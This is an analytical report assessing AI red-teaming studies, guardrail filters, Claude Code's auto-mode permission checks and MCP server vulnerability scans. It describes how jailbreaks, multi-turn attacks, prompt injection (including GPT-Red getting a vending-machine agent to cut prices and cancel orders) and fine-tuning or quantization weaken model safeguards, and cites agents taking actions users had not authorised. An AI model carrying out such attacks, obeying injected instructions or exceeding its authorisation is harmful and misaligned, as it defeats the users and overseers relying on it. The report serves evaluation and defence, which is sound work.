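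In the CBRN study, each model answered each version of a prompt once, always choosing the likeliest next token. A real attacker can try again or build up a conversation. When Cisco tested 15 closed models in 2026, attacks succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time with single prompts and 7.9% to 88.3% with longer conversations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026). The CBRN figures may therefore overstate real help, since they include repetition, and understate what a persistent attacker could extract.

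### Do the safeguards only recognise keywords?

Kumar and colleagues concluded from the jump between 33.8% and 86.0% that safeguards rely mainly on keyword filters and superficial patterns, without a deeper understanding of harmful intent. The data don't fully support this conclusion, which also suits Enkrypt AI's business of selling extra filters.

Disguising text to get past keyword filters raised the median rate on the FORTRESS prompts only from 60.3% to 63.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. If the safeguards mostly looked for keywords, hiding the keywords should have been very effective. The misleading context worked much better, possibly because models understood the request but accepted the context as a good reason to answer. Disguised requests may also have failed because the models couldn't read them. The study had no test that could distinguish between these explanations.

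The paper reports that the strongest attack also doubled the "success rate" on the harmless FORTRESS prompts, but it doesn't explain what success means for a harmless request. The attack may have drawn out harmful material that the prompts hadn't asked for, or the measure may have partly counted ordinary cooperation. The data still support the narrower conclusion that a model's record on direct requests poorly predicts how it will behave under attack.

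### What cheap, repeated tests are good for

A test that measures absolute danger poorly can still show a buyer which model to avoid, because large gaps in scores usually remain when the judge changes. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges rated one attack 58 to 91 percentage points above the other, even though they disagreed about small differences between models. The 81-point gap between Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Small is too large for the judging to explain, though a five-point gap would be weak evidence of a difference.

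Rankings apply only to the kind of attack tested. In Cisco's results, the models ranked differently on single prompts than in conversations. Tests that every model fails are useless for ranking. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that an attack's value as evidence depends on how much its success rate differs between safe and unsafe models, not on how high that rate is. By that standard, the 100% scores on SAGE-RT's broad categories give almost no evidence of which models are safer. The same is true of the statement in Anaconda's announcement that Enkrypt AI found exploitable categories in the models of every leading provider it tested.

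Repeated tests are most convincing when a company compares a system with an earlier version of it. If the prompts and the judge stay the same, many of their faults affect both scores alike, and a sudden rise in the score suggests that something broke. Enkrypt AI's pre-release tests serve this purpose. Scores can change quickly. VentureBeat reported that outside testers' attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 89% of attempts at first, but in less than 1% within two weeks, after OpenAI patched it.

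A system can pass a test and still fail later, and Kaur, who works at the security vendor APIsec, gives a way to calculate how likely a test is to miss a problem. If a system fails on 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With only 200 prompts, they would miss the problem about 13% of the time. If the accounts agent paid a fraudulent invoice once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 200 invoices would find no failures 98% of the time. Small tests are therefore useful for finding common failures, but they usually miss failures this rare, even expensive ones.

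A fixed set of prompts also becomes less useful over time. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that security tests must keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target and its defences. A company needs to add new prompts to find weaknesses it has missed, while keeping the old ones so that it can compare versions of a model.

### Why a modified model needs a new test

A test result applies only to the version of the model tested. Companies often fine-tune or compress an open-weight model before they use it. The usual form of compression, quantization, stores each parameter with fewer digits. Both fine-tuning and quantization can weaken a model's refusals without any obvious loss of ability.

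*Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites Enkrypt AI's 2024 work for the finding that fine-tuning and quantization can make models easier to attack. Other researchers had already shown in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken safeguards even when the training data were harmless. According to the survey, this happens because training for a new task changes some of the parameters that earlier safety training had set. The accounts firm could therefore weaken a model's safeguards just by training it on ten years of invoices.

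Early evidence on compression was narrower. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) describes one study that linked stronger quantization to more successful jailbreaks but tested only one attack, and only on Llama models. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) extends the concern to shortcuts in the calculations a model makes while running, so a company could weaken a model's safeguards without changing its stored parameters. *MOMAT* (2026), a proposal for defending compressed models, suggests that rounding during compression distorts the model's internal representation of a prompt, so a harmful request can look harmless. It presents this explanation as background, not as its own finding.

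A company cannot use these results to calculate the effect on its own model, because the effect depends on the model, the data and the compression method. The practical solution is to test the exact version it will use. This matters for the compressed models in Anaconda's catalogue, because the original model's security score may not hold for them.

### How others automate red-teaming

SAGE-RT generates its prompts in advance, without using the target's responses. GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, tries an attack, revises it based on the target's response and submits the best version. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time, rewarding the attacker for valid breaks and the defenders for resisting attacks and finishing their original task.

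GPT-Red mostly looks for prompt injections, so its results are not comparable with the CBRN study's, but they are more relevant to a company that uses an agent. In scenarios from a public competition, it found more working attacks than human red-teamers had. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut prices and cancel another customer's order, much as a fraudster might manipulate the accounts agent.

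OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of attempts against the new model in the competition scenarios. On attacks and tasks held back from training, including the strongest attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89%. A company could choose either result as its headline figure for the same model.

Academic researchers have mostly widened the range of attacks. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) combines 27 attack methods with 240 harmful behaviours, for 6,480 tests, whereas Enkrypt AI's CBRN study used three forms of each prompt. *SSP-Bench* (2026) bases some of its prompts on reports of real AI incidents, which should make them more like the requests models actually receive.

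Enkrypt AI can put the same questions to models from competing companies. OpenAI's paper covers only OpenAI's models, so a buyer can't use it to compare them with rivals' models. But Enkrypt AI lacks OpenAI's computing power and can't retrain a closed model that fails.

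## How do the guardrails decide what to block, and what do they cost?

Most guardrails score each piece of text for how harmful it looks and block anything above a threshold. Suppose the accounts firm's filter gives an ordinary invoice 0.1 and the fraudster's invoice, with its hidden line, 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 separates them. But an honest supplier's email saying it has changed banks might score 0.6, because it looks a lot like a fraud. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would let that email through, but it would also let through a more careful fraudster's message that scores 0.65.

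These scores are invented, but anyone who sets up such a filter faces the same choice. The choice gets harder when attacks vary. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which proposes a fast filter, shows that different types of attack produce different ranges of scores, so a threshold that catches one type may miss another.

### Three ways to judge a text

In April 2025, five researchers at Enkrypt AI compared the common designs. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, sorted them into three types. (The paper misspells the surname of its first author, Divyanshu Kumar.)

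A company can send its text to an outside filtering service, such as Microsoft's Azure Content Safety or Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, which scores the text and applies the threshold. The company doesn't have to run or maintain the filter, but it can't see how the service scores the text.

A company can do the same job with a small trained classifier that it runs itself. These classifiers usually build on BERT, a type of language model that reads text but doesn't write it. Developers train the model on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and it estimates the probability that a new text is harmful.

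The remaining design uses a large language model, such as GPT-4o, as a judge. The model receives written instructions along with the text and returns "accept" or "reject". The judge usually has no numerical threshold, so a developer makes it stricter or more lenient by rewriting the instructions.

The paper defines four costs for all three designs:

- Missed harm = P(accepted | harmful), the probability that harmful content gets through.
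- False positive rate = P(blocked | harmless), the probability that the filter blocks harmless content.
- Lost usefulness = E[U(y) − U(y′)]. Here y is the model's original answer, y′ is what remains of it after filtering, U is a score for how well an answer does its job, and E means the average.
- Delay = E[Δt], the average extra time that the check takes.

The rate of missed harm and the rate of false positives mean little separately, because a filter can bring either one to zero by blocking everything or blocking nothing. Lost usefulness covers subtler damage, such as when a filter deletes every account number from the office agent's emails. The emails still go out, but a supplier who asked where its money went won't find out.

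### Enkrypt AI's test of itself and its competitors

Kumar and colleagues tested 22 configurations: five open-source filters, services from five providers, and four large language models with three sets of instructions each. The simplest instructions listed ten kinds of violation. A longer version defined them, and the longest also made the model reason in four steps before answering.

The team used ten datasets. Five contained attacks: SAGE, which Enkrypt AI built with its SAGE-RT method; the public sets WildJailbreak and XTRAM; and the team's own two collections, one of very long prompts and one of jailbreaks that had worked on leading models. The other five tested whether filters would block harmless requests. One of these, PHTest, consists of harmless prompts that look harmful.

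The table shows some of the scores, where 1 is perfect, and the delay on the attack sets.

| System | SAGE | WildJailbreak | Long prompts | PHTest | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI's service | 0.904 | 0.843 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.05 s |
| Azure | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.773 | 1.000 | 0.07 s |
| Vijil's open-source classifier | 0.938 | 0.887 | 0.451 | 0.841 | 0.06 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed instructions | 0.967 | 0.862 | 0.482 | 0.957 | 0.59 s |
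| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 0.986 | 0.895 | 0.769 | 0.857 | 8.59 s |

Claude with step-by-step reasoning took about 180 times as long as Enkrypt AI's service, and a person chatting to a model would notice the extra eight seconds. The reasoning often helped little. On SAGE and WildJailbreak, Claude did no better with it than with detailed instructions alone, although it improved on long prompts. Mistral Large got worse on the advanced jailbreaks, where its score fell from 0.963 to 0.789.

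Enkrypt AI's employees were testing their own company's product, and the company had built or collected three of the five attack sets. Its service still ranked 17th of 22 on SAGE, the company's own dataset, so the test did not consistently favor it. The results on long prompts are more suspect, because Enkrypt AI's service got a perfect score and the next best system got 0.840. Many filters read only about the first 4,000 tokens of a text, so one that reads further has a real advantage, but the team knew about that weakness when it collected the prompts.

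All the results describe products as they were in early 2025, including Enkrypt AI's own filter.

### What a score of 0.904 means

The scores are F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Precision is the share of a filter's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of harmful items that it catches. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a new AI processor that also tests safety filters, gives the usual definition, the harmonic mean of the two:

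F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a dataset contains only attacks, every alarm is right and precision is 1. The formula then reduces to F1 = 2 × recall ÷ (1 + recall), which rearranges to:

Recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

On a set that contains only attacks, an F1 score of 0.904 means the filter caught about 82% of them and missed 18%. Kumar and colleagues used a weighted F1, which averages the scores for harmful and harmless items in proportion to their numbers, but the result is the same when every item is harmful.

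The conversion works only if the set contains one kind of item, and the paper's appendix on its datasets is blank. Azure's results provide an indirect check. Azure scored 1.000 on PHTest and on two sets of ordinary requests, so it seems to let harmless text through. If SAGE included many harmless prompts, Azure would have scored higher by passing them. It scored only 0.010, so at most about 7% of SAGE can be harmless, and the estimate of 82% is reasonable. The same check can't rule out harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, where they could make up as much as a third of the set. If all the WildJailbreak prompts were attacks, Enkrypt AI's service caught 73% of them.

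For PHTest, the formula converts a filter's score into the share of harmless prompts it correctly let through. Enkrypt AI's score of 0.920 becomes 85%, so its filter blocked about 15% of them. That may be tolerable because PHTest's prompts were chosen to look harmful. But the filter's scores of 0.976 and 0.982 on two sets of ordinary requests imply that it wrongly blocked 4.7% and 3.5% of them, which is a lot for a busy service.

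Amazon's filter scored just 0.112 on a popular collection of ready-made prompts, so it must have blocked more than nine in ten. This may be because many of them, like many jailbreaks, have the model play a role.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a small false positive rate causes trouble when attacks are rare. As an illustration, suppose a company receives a million requests and 1,000 of them are hostile. Its filter catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

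- Attacks blocked: 90% of 1,000 = 900
- Harmless requests blocked: 2% of 999,000 = 19,980
- Share of alarms that are right: 900 ÷ (900 + 19,980) = 4.3%

The filter classifies 98% of all requests correctly, but more than 95% of its alarms are false. Reviewing the alarms would take a person 348 hours at one minute each.

Better detection would hardly change this. If a filter caught all 1,000 attacks with the same false positive rate, still only 4.8% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise the share to 47%. A company that wants to use alarms as evidence of an attack should therefore care more about reducing false positives than about catching the last few percent of attacks. But if one missed attack could empty its bank account, it may accept thousands of false alarms.

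The calculation also depends on how common attacks are. With the same filter, a larger share of alarms will be real attacks on a public chatbot that thousands of people try to break than on an internal tool for accountants. A vendor can't calculate that share for a customer without knowing the customer's traffic.

### The claim of a cut from 6% to 0.6%

VentureBeat attributed this result, from February 2024, to an unnamed Fortune 500 company.

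Two months later, Enkrypt AI published an experiment with almost the same numbers. *Increased LLM Vulnerabilities from Fine-tuning and Quantization* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small classifier in front of Llama2-7B cut the jailbreak success rate from 6% to 0.67%. The customer result may well come from the same test or an earlier run of it.

The experiment used 50 harmful requests. A success rate of 0.67% would be a third of one request, so the team must have repeated the test. The percentages fit three runs, or 150 attempts, with successful jailbreaks falling from nine to one. That is probably a real improvement, but one success is too few to support a precise claim of a tenfold cut.

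The attacker was an automated system that revised its prompt after each failure, including when the filter blocked it, until it succeeded or ran out of tries. Against this attacker, the filter helped all nine models the team tested it on, by factors of 2.7 to 18.

Llama2-7B was hard to jailbreak even without the filter. On Mistral-7B, the same filter cut the attack success rate from 85.3% to 31.3%, but attacks still succeeded about five times as often as on unfiltered Llama2-7B. A customer whose model was easy to jailbreak could have gained more by switching models than by buying a filter.

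Kumar and colleagues gave no false positive rate. Blocking every prompt would have cut successful attacks to zero, so their result shows that the filter stopped attacks but not whether it let through enough legitimate prompts to be usable.

### What independent tests have found

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 filters from 17 developers for detection, false positives, delay and price. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells guardrails. They criticised an earlier public ranking because it was published by a guardrail vendor whose own products came top in most categories.

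Small specialised filters did as well as large language models on text that was clearly harmful or harmless. The best systems of both kinds caught 93% to 96% of harmful items, and the specialised ones were typically about five times as fast. Qwen3Guard-8B, a free filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, caught 94.9% of harmful requests without flagging any of the 300 harmless ones.

Jailbreaks were much harder for the specialised filters. Every dedicated jailbreak detector wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, used as a judge, caught 86.4% and wrongly flagged 12.5%.

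Whether all of those count as mistakes depends on the customer. Waibl and colleagues counted harmless questions as harmless even when they were worded like attacks. A public chatbot should probably answer such questions, but the accounts firm has no reason to expect jailbreak wording in an invoice and might want an alert.

The ranking changed again for prompt injection, the main danger for the office agent. PIGuard, a small free detector, caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the general models, because they were instructed to look for harm, not injections. But a company that chooses a filter by its jailbreak score could easily get a poor one for its agent.

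The same study found a problem with test prompts written by a language model. A small Mistral model scored about 97% in an early run, far ahead of the others, but another Mistral model had written some of the prompts. The small model's score dropped to 94% after the team had unrelated models paraphrase those prompts. Waibl and colleagues concluded that models can recognise the style of related models. Language models also wrote SAGE, so scores on it could have the same problem.

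### Unfamiliar prompts and attackers who adapt

Scores on published prompts can greatly overstate how well a guardrail works. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten free guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, most of them from public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B, which did best overall, was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts but only 33.8% accurate on 145 new ones, which often presented a harmful request as business or academic research.

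The new set was small and deliberately difficult, so 33.8% isn't an estimate of how the filter would perform in an office. But the drop suggests that the filter had learned to recognise familiar attacks better than harm in general, possibly because it was trained on prompts from the public tests. One of IBM's Granite Guardian models lost only 6.5 points on the new prompts, but it sometimes carried out the harmful request it was supposed to check.

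Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They ran well-known jailbreaks against models with filters on both input and output, and at least one filter could detect nearly every method. Earlier studies had mostly attacked models without filters, so they probably overstated how often jailbreaks work on real products.

"At least one filter" is a generous standard, though, since a company doesn't know in advance which one will work. It could run several, but their false positives would add up. Five filters that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests would together flag almost 10% of them if their mistakes were independent. Xin and colleagues also found that reducing false positives needed more work.

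Real attackers can study a filter and change their approach. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker and a guardrail respond to each other over several rounds. The guardrail ended up stopping just under half of the attacks with almost no false positives, a better result than the alternatives they tried. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports steadier protection from its own filter against attackers who adapt, while Meta's Prompt Guard did badly against at least one of them.

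The studies by Young and by Xin and colleagues did not include Enkrypt AI's filter, so their numbers don't apply to it directly. But the studies do suggest that a buyer should ask for results on prompts that the vendor has never seen and that come from an attacker who knows the filter is there.

### Filters on what an agent does

The worst thing the office agent can output is a payment. A request to pay €9,000 contains no harmful words, so a filter has to compare the action with what the firm has asked for.

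Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a similar filter in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the actions the agent asked permission for, and that many stopped paying attention. In auto mode, a language model decides instead. Routine actions, such as reading a file, skip the check. The rest go through a quick test that errs on the side of blocking, and any that it flags go to a slower test that uses reasoning.

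| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick test alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both tests | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower test checks only the actions that the quick one stopped, and it can release them. Adding it could therefore only reduce false positives and increase misses. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff because it had built the filter to avoid constant interruptions. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could be quite different.

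*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same system from outside on 253 deliberately ambiguous actions, where the user had authorised one thing but not something close to it. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the filter, because auto mode automatically allows edits inside the project folder. Among the unauthorised actions that the filter should have judged, it still missed 70.3%.

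These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because a filter can work well on typical actions and still fail on borderline ones, which Ji and colleagues chose on purpose. For the accounts firm, the borderline cases may be the ones that matter, since a fraudster will try to make a false payment look like an authorised one.

Auto mode did much better against prompt injection in a later test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its newer models. The attempts came from 72 scenarios the testers had kept from Anthropic. Willison (2026), who had predicted a disaster with coding agents that year, welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. The test measured the model and the filter together, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

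A filter built for text may misclassify actions. In *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents, the strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A small classifier caused 14 of those errors. It had been trained on the text of prompt injections, so it mistook ordinary actions, such as sending an email, for attacks. When the system stopped using the classifier for those kinds of action, it blocked none of the 50.

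In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch when they tested guardrails on long series of tool calls. Success correlated strongly (0.79) with a model's skill at handling structured data, the machine-readable format that tool calls use, but hardly at all with its performance on standard jailbreak tests. Enkrypt AI's 2025 scores all come from prompts, so they are weak evidence of how well its MCP gateway would screen a payment.

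Errors and delays also accumulate over a long task. If an agent takes 30 steps and a filter blocks 2% of harmless steps, it will interrupt about 45% of tasks, assuming the errors are independent. At 0.4%, it will interrupt about 11%. A check that takes 0.05 seconds adds 1.5 seconds to the task, and one that takes 8.6 seconds adds more than four minutes. To limit the disruption, Anthropic gives the agent the reason for a block and lets it try another way. It calls in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

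### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Kumar and colleagues argued that any attempt to reduce missed harm will "necessarily" lower usefulness or usability, and called this the No Free Lunch Hypothesis. Something close to it follows logically for a single filter with a fixed way of scoring. Lowering the threshold can't reduce false positives, because the filter still blocks everything it blocked before and perhaps more, and raising the threshold can't reduce misses. The filter can avoid this trade-off only if it scores every harmful item above every harmless one.

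When the team gave GPT-4o more detailed instructions, it missed fewer SAGE attacks (about 5%, down from about 11%) but wrongly blocked more PHTest prompts (about 7%, up from about 5%).

The hypothesis, however, covers every possible filter, and the experiment can't prove that because it compared finished products at one setting each. The results include F1 scores and delays but no measurements of lost usefulness. With detailed instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Enkrypt AI's service on SAGE, WildJailbreak and PHTest, but with a delay of about half a second. Step-by-step reasoning made Mistral Large slower, worse at catching the advanced jailbreaks and more likely to block harmless prompts.

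Later work shows clearer improvements in both blocking harmful actions and allowing legitimate ones. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested filters that check a coding agent's actions against a written policy. Adding examples to the policy raised the detection rate of Perplexity's filter from 86.4% to 98.5% and cut its false positive rate from 1.12% to 0.37%. Microsoft's and OpenAI's filters also improved on both measures. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that its filter, which also explains to the agent what was wrong, cut harmful tool calls by 65% and helped agents under attack finish about 10% more of their legitimate work.

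Someone had to write those examples, and a model takes longer to read a longer policy. But defending the hypothesis on those grounds reduces it to the claim that improvements take time or effort. A company that can reduce both kinds of error by spending an afternoon on its policy shouldn't refuse because of a paper's claim that the trade-off is unavoidable.

An honest supplier and a fraudster can send the accounts firm exactly the same email about a new bank account. A filter that reads only the email must treat both the same way, however good its scoring is. The firm can tell the two senders apart only with outside information, for example by phoning the supplier on a number it already has.

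## What do 143,000 reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers mean?

MCP servers are programs that offer tools to agents. When Anaconda announced the deal, it said Enkrypt AI had scanned more than 268,000 tools on 25,000 of these servers in the previous two months and found more than 143,000 vulnerabilities, affecting 73% of the servers. That is an average of about 5.7 vulnerabilities per server, or 7.8 per affected server.

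The 143,000 reported vulnerabilities are warnings from an automated scanner. They don't show that attackers can break into three in four MCP servers, and Anaconda gave no method, severity breakdown or error rate with the figure. When researchers at another company checked a sample of similar warnings, they could confirm only about 4% as flaws that an attacker could use.

### What Enkrypt AI has published about its scans

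Enkrypt AI's documentation for programmers gives a partial breakdown. The page *Get MCP Hub Scan Statistics* shows a sample reply from the company's scan database, and the totals match the announcement: 268,213 tools on 25,268 servers, with 143,524 vulnerabilities on 18,472 of those servers. The sample lists 7,855 of the vulnerabilities (5.5%) as critical, and these affect 1,834 servers, or 7% of those scanned.

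Parts of the sample are clearly placeholders. It repeats the number 7,855 for high, medium and low severity, and the four severity rows together cover less than a quarter of the total. It also lists only 4 servers scanned that month, which is hard to reconcile with 25,000 in two months unless the month had just begun. The critical row may well be genuine, because its counts and percentages fit the totals. Enkrypt AI could settle the matter by publishing the full breakdown, which customers with a special data licence can already get, according to its *MCP Hub*.

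Enkrypt AI's *We Scanned 1,000 MCP Servers. ~33% Had Critical Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported an earlier scan, in which 32% of servers had at least one critical flaw. The August 2026 figure of 73% counts servers with a flaw of any severity, so the difference doesn't mean that the problem more than doubled. The 2025 post also reports that 41% of servers had authorization problems, so at least 41% had some kind of flaw then. The true share could have been much higher, since the percentages for the six types of flaw in the post add up to 161%.

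If the critical row in the sample is right, the like-for-like figure fell from 32% to 7%. That wouldn't prove that servers had become safer, because the earlier scan covered the 1,000 leading servers and the later one covered 25 times as many. Enkrypt AI may also have changed its scanner or its scoring between the two scans. The average number of findings per server rose only slightly, from 5.2 to 5.7.

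### What the scanner looks for

A customer gives the scanner the address of a public code repository or package and gets a report within about ten minutes. According to Enkrypt AI, the scanner makes four kinds of check:

- Configuration: whether the server requires a login, limits how long a request can run and is isolated from the rest of the computer.
- Code: whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation, such as deleting a file.
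- Tools: whether a tool's description contains hidden instructions, or changes after users have approved it.
- Network: whether the server encrypts its connections properly, and whether an attacker could make it contact machines on its owner's internal network.

Each finding gets a severity score out of 10, and Enkrypt AI classifies scores of 9.0 or higher as critical. The table explains the main types of flaw and gives the share of servers that had each one in the 2025 scan.

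| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization bypass | Use data or functions that belong to someone else | 41% |
| Prompt injection | Send instructions to the agent through a tool's output | 35% |
| Command injection | Add a command of their own to one that the server runs | 28% |
| Network flaws | Intercept traffic or reach internal machines | 23% |
| Path traversal | Read or change files outside the permitted folder | 19% |
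| Resource exhaustion | Crash or stall the server with excessive requests | 15% |

The prompt injection figure shows how broad these categories are. Enkrypt AI's description covers tools that pass on outside data directly in their output, so the accounts firm's email tool would qualify just by handing emails to the agent. The risk is real, but the email server's developer can't remove it by fixing a bug.

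It is also unclear how much of a server the scanner analyses. In a 2025 post, Enkrypt AI promised to analyse the complete codebase, including every dependency. The later *MCP Hub* documentation describes a narrower process: the scanner finds a server's tools and then analyses "the metadata", which would normally mean their names, descriptions and expected inputs. This may just be loose wording. But a scanner that read only the description of a file-saving tool could not reliably tell whether its code lets an attacker overwrite any file on the computer. Enkrypt AI's own product page gives the same reason for reading the code.

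The company has since added scans of live servers. Customers connect the scanner to a running server through the programming interface and supply login details. The accounts firm could therefore test the bank's remote server without having its code, if the bank agreed.

Two other products, a registry and a gateway, build on the scans. The registry works like an app store and shows each server's security score and the date of its last scan. The paid version lets a company require approval before anyone uses a new server. The gateway can protect a flawed server until its developer repairs it. For example, if a tool is open to command injection, the gateway can reject requests that contain suspicious commands. According to Enkrypt AI's *How Enkrypt’s Secure MCP Gateway and MCP Scanner Prevent Top Attacks* (2025), the gateway also checks tool descriptions when an agent first requests the list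 of tools. Administrators set the filters separately for each server, so one forgotten setting can leave a server unchecked.

### When a tool is supposed to run commands

Enkrypt AI's main example in 2025 was a server for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many computers. Administrators control Kubernetes by typing commands that begin with "kubectl". The server, by a developer who goes by feiskyer, has a tool that passes the text of such a command to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. Enkrypt AI reported 26 vulnerabilities in the server, including 13 critical command injections with a score of 9.8.

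This tool is meant to run commands, and an agent with permission to delete Kubernetes applications can do enormous damage without exploiting any flaw. The flaw was that the shell would also run a second command added after the first, even one unrelated to Kubernetes, so anyone who could reach the tool could take over the computer it ran on. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59377* (2025) records that the attack also worked in the server's read-only mode, so an administrator who had turned that mode on to be safe would have been wrong about what the agent could do.

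That makes it a real vulnerability. It had been in CVE, the public list of known software flaws, since 15 September 2025, more than three weeks before Enkrypt AI's post.

The number of vulnerabilities in this server is less certain. The three types that Enkrypt AI lists add up to 25, not 26, and its product page shows only 5 issues for the same server. The developer may have fixed some, or Enkrypt AI may have changed how it counts. Thirteen command injections may also be one mistake reported thirteen times. If several tools share an unsafe function, a scanner can report each tool, although the developer only needs to fix the function. The total of 143,000 could include many such repeats.

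Severity scores are not much more reliable. The same server had settings to block commands that change or delete things, but they checked only the first command in a chain, so a deletion could get through if it followed a harmless command. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59376* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, scores this flaw at 3.7, or low, though it might be more serious for someone who relied on those settings to protect a running business.

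A different Kubernetes server is harder to judge. It has a tool that users expect to run commands inside an application. According to Corgea's *mcp-server-kubernetes has potential security issue in exec_in_pod tool*, the tool still received a CVE number and a medium score of 6.4, because it passed some commands to a shell unchecked and a prompt injection could make an agent run commands the user hadn't asked for. But anyone allowed to use the tool could already run commands in that application. A sensible test is whether a flaw gives people a power the server's owner meant to withhold. The feiskyer server's flaw clearly does, but reasonable people could disagree about this one.

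### How accurate is the scanner?

In a 2025 post, Enkrypt AI claimed "98% accuracy on critical vulnerabilities" and no false positives among critical findings. On its product page, it advertises a 98% "detection rate", which is a different measure. Measuring a detection rate requires servers whose flaws are already known, while counting false positives requires someone to check the scanner's warnings.

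Neither page describes a test that supports any of these numbers. In the 2025 scan, about 320 servers had at least one critical finding, so confirming that none of the findings was false would have taken a lot of expert work. Enkrypt AI doesn't explain who did that work or how.

A perfect record would also be remarkable given other researchers' results with language models. Enkrypt AI describes its scanner as "agentic static analysis", which suggests that a model reads the code and flags what looks dangerous. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser tried a very similar approach and then checked the model's answers.

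### From 17,558 warnings to 93 flaws

Alfredo Oliveira and David Fiser work at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. They collected about 19,000 open-source repositories of MCP servers and reduced the warnings in stages:

1. An agent running on Google's Gemini read the code and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. The researchers looked at several and found that the model was flagging every potential problem, although they had told it not to.
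2. The same model, with a more critical prompt, removed the obvious mistakes. Just over 15,000 warnings remained.
3. The researchers drew a random sample of 2,287 of these. An agent running on a different model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, kept 438.
4. The researchers reviewed the 438 by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable.

Even after three passes by language models, only 21% of the remaining warnings were correct. The 93 confirmed flaws are 4.1% of the whole sample.

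In 56% of the 438 false warnings, the agent had ignored the context rather than invented a flaw. For example, it might warn that an attacker could change a database through a tool when the server openly allowed its users to change that database. It also flagged servers that run on a user's own computer, where anyone able to attack the server would already have access to the machine. In another 17%, the agent reported missing logins, which Oliveira and Fiser had told it to ignore. They judged about 5% to be real flaws that attackers were very unlikely to use. They also warned that some of the cases they dismissed for context could still be exploitable.

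The most common confirmed flaw was SQL injection (26%), in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Flaws that let attackers run their own code made up 22.5%, and path traversal 19%. Repositories with signs of AI-written code, such as emoji in the source, were overrepresented, making up 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws against a conservative estimate of at least 20% of all repositories. AI tools may write less secure code, but these signs are also easier to find in large projects, which have more places for flaws.

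Oliveira and Fiser went on to estimate the total. They took 4.1% of 19,000 and got about 770, which they describe in some places as vulnerabilities and in others as repositories. But 4.1% is the share of *warnings* that were real, and there is no reason why the same share of *repositories* should have a flaw. Applied to the 15,000 warnings, the rate gives a lower number:

93 ÷ 2,287 × 15,000 ≈ 610 exploitable flaws

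The 93 flaws came from 68 repositories. Scaling up the 68 in the same way gives about 450 affected repositories, or 2.3% of the total. Even that is probably too high, because a full count would find more flaws in the 68 already counted.

These figures could also be too low because the Claude agent dismissed 1,849 warnings that no person reviewed. In the researchers' worst case, where it recognised only 60% of the real flaws, the total rises from 610 to about 1,020. Nobody measured how many flaws the Gemini agent had missed at the start.

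The same rate can't be used to estimate how many of Enkrypt AI's 143,000 findings are real flaws. The two scanners use different instructions and may use different models, and Enkrypt AI counts some problems that Oliveira and Fiser excluded. Its scanner also produced about six times as many warnings per server. The extra warnings might be flaws that the Gemini agent missed, the result of a broader definition of a flaw, or mistakes. Enkrypt AI could estimate its own error rate by having experts review a few hundred randomly chosen findings.

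### Tests of other scanners

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard and counts a flaw only if an agent can trigger it. The system first traces outside input through a server's code to see whether it can reach a dangerous operation. It then starts the server, connects an agent and keeps rewriting a prompt until the agent triggers that operation or the attempts run out.

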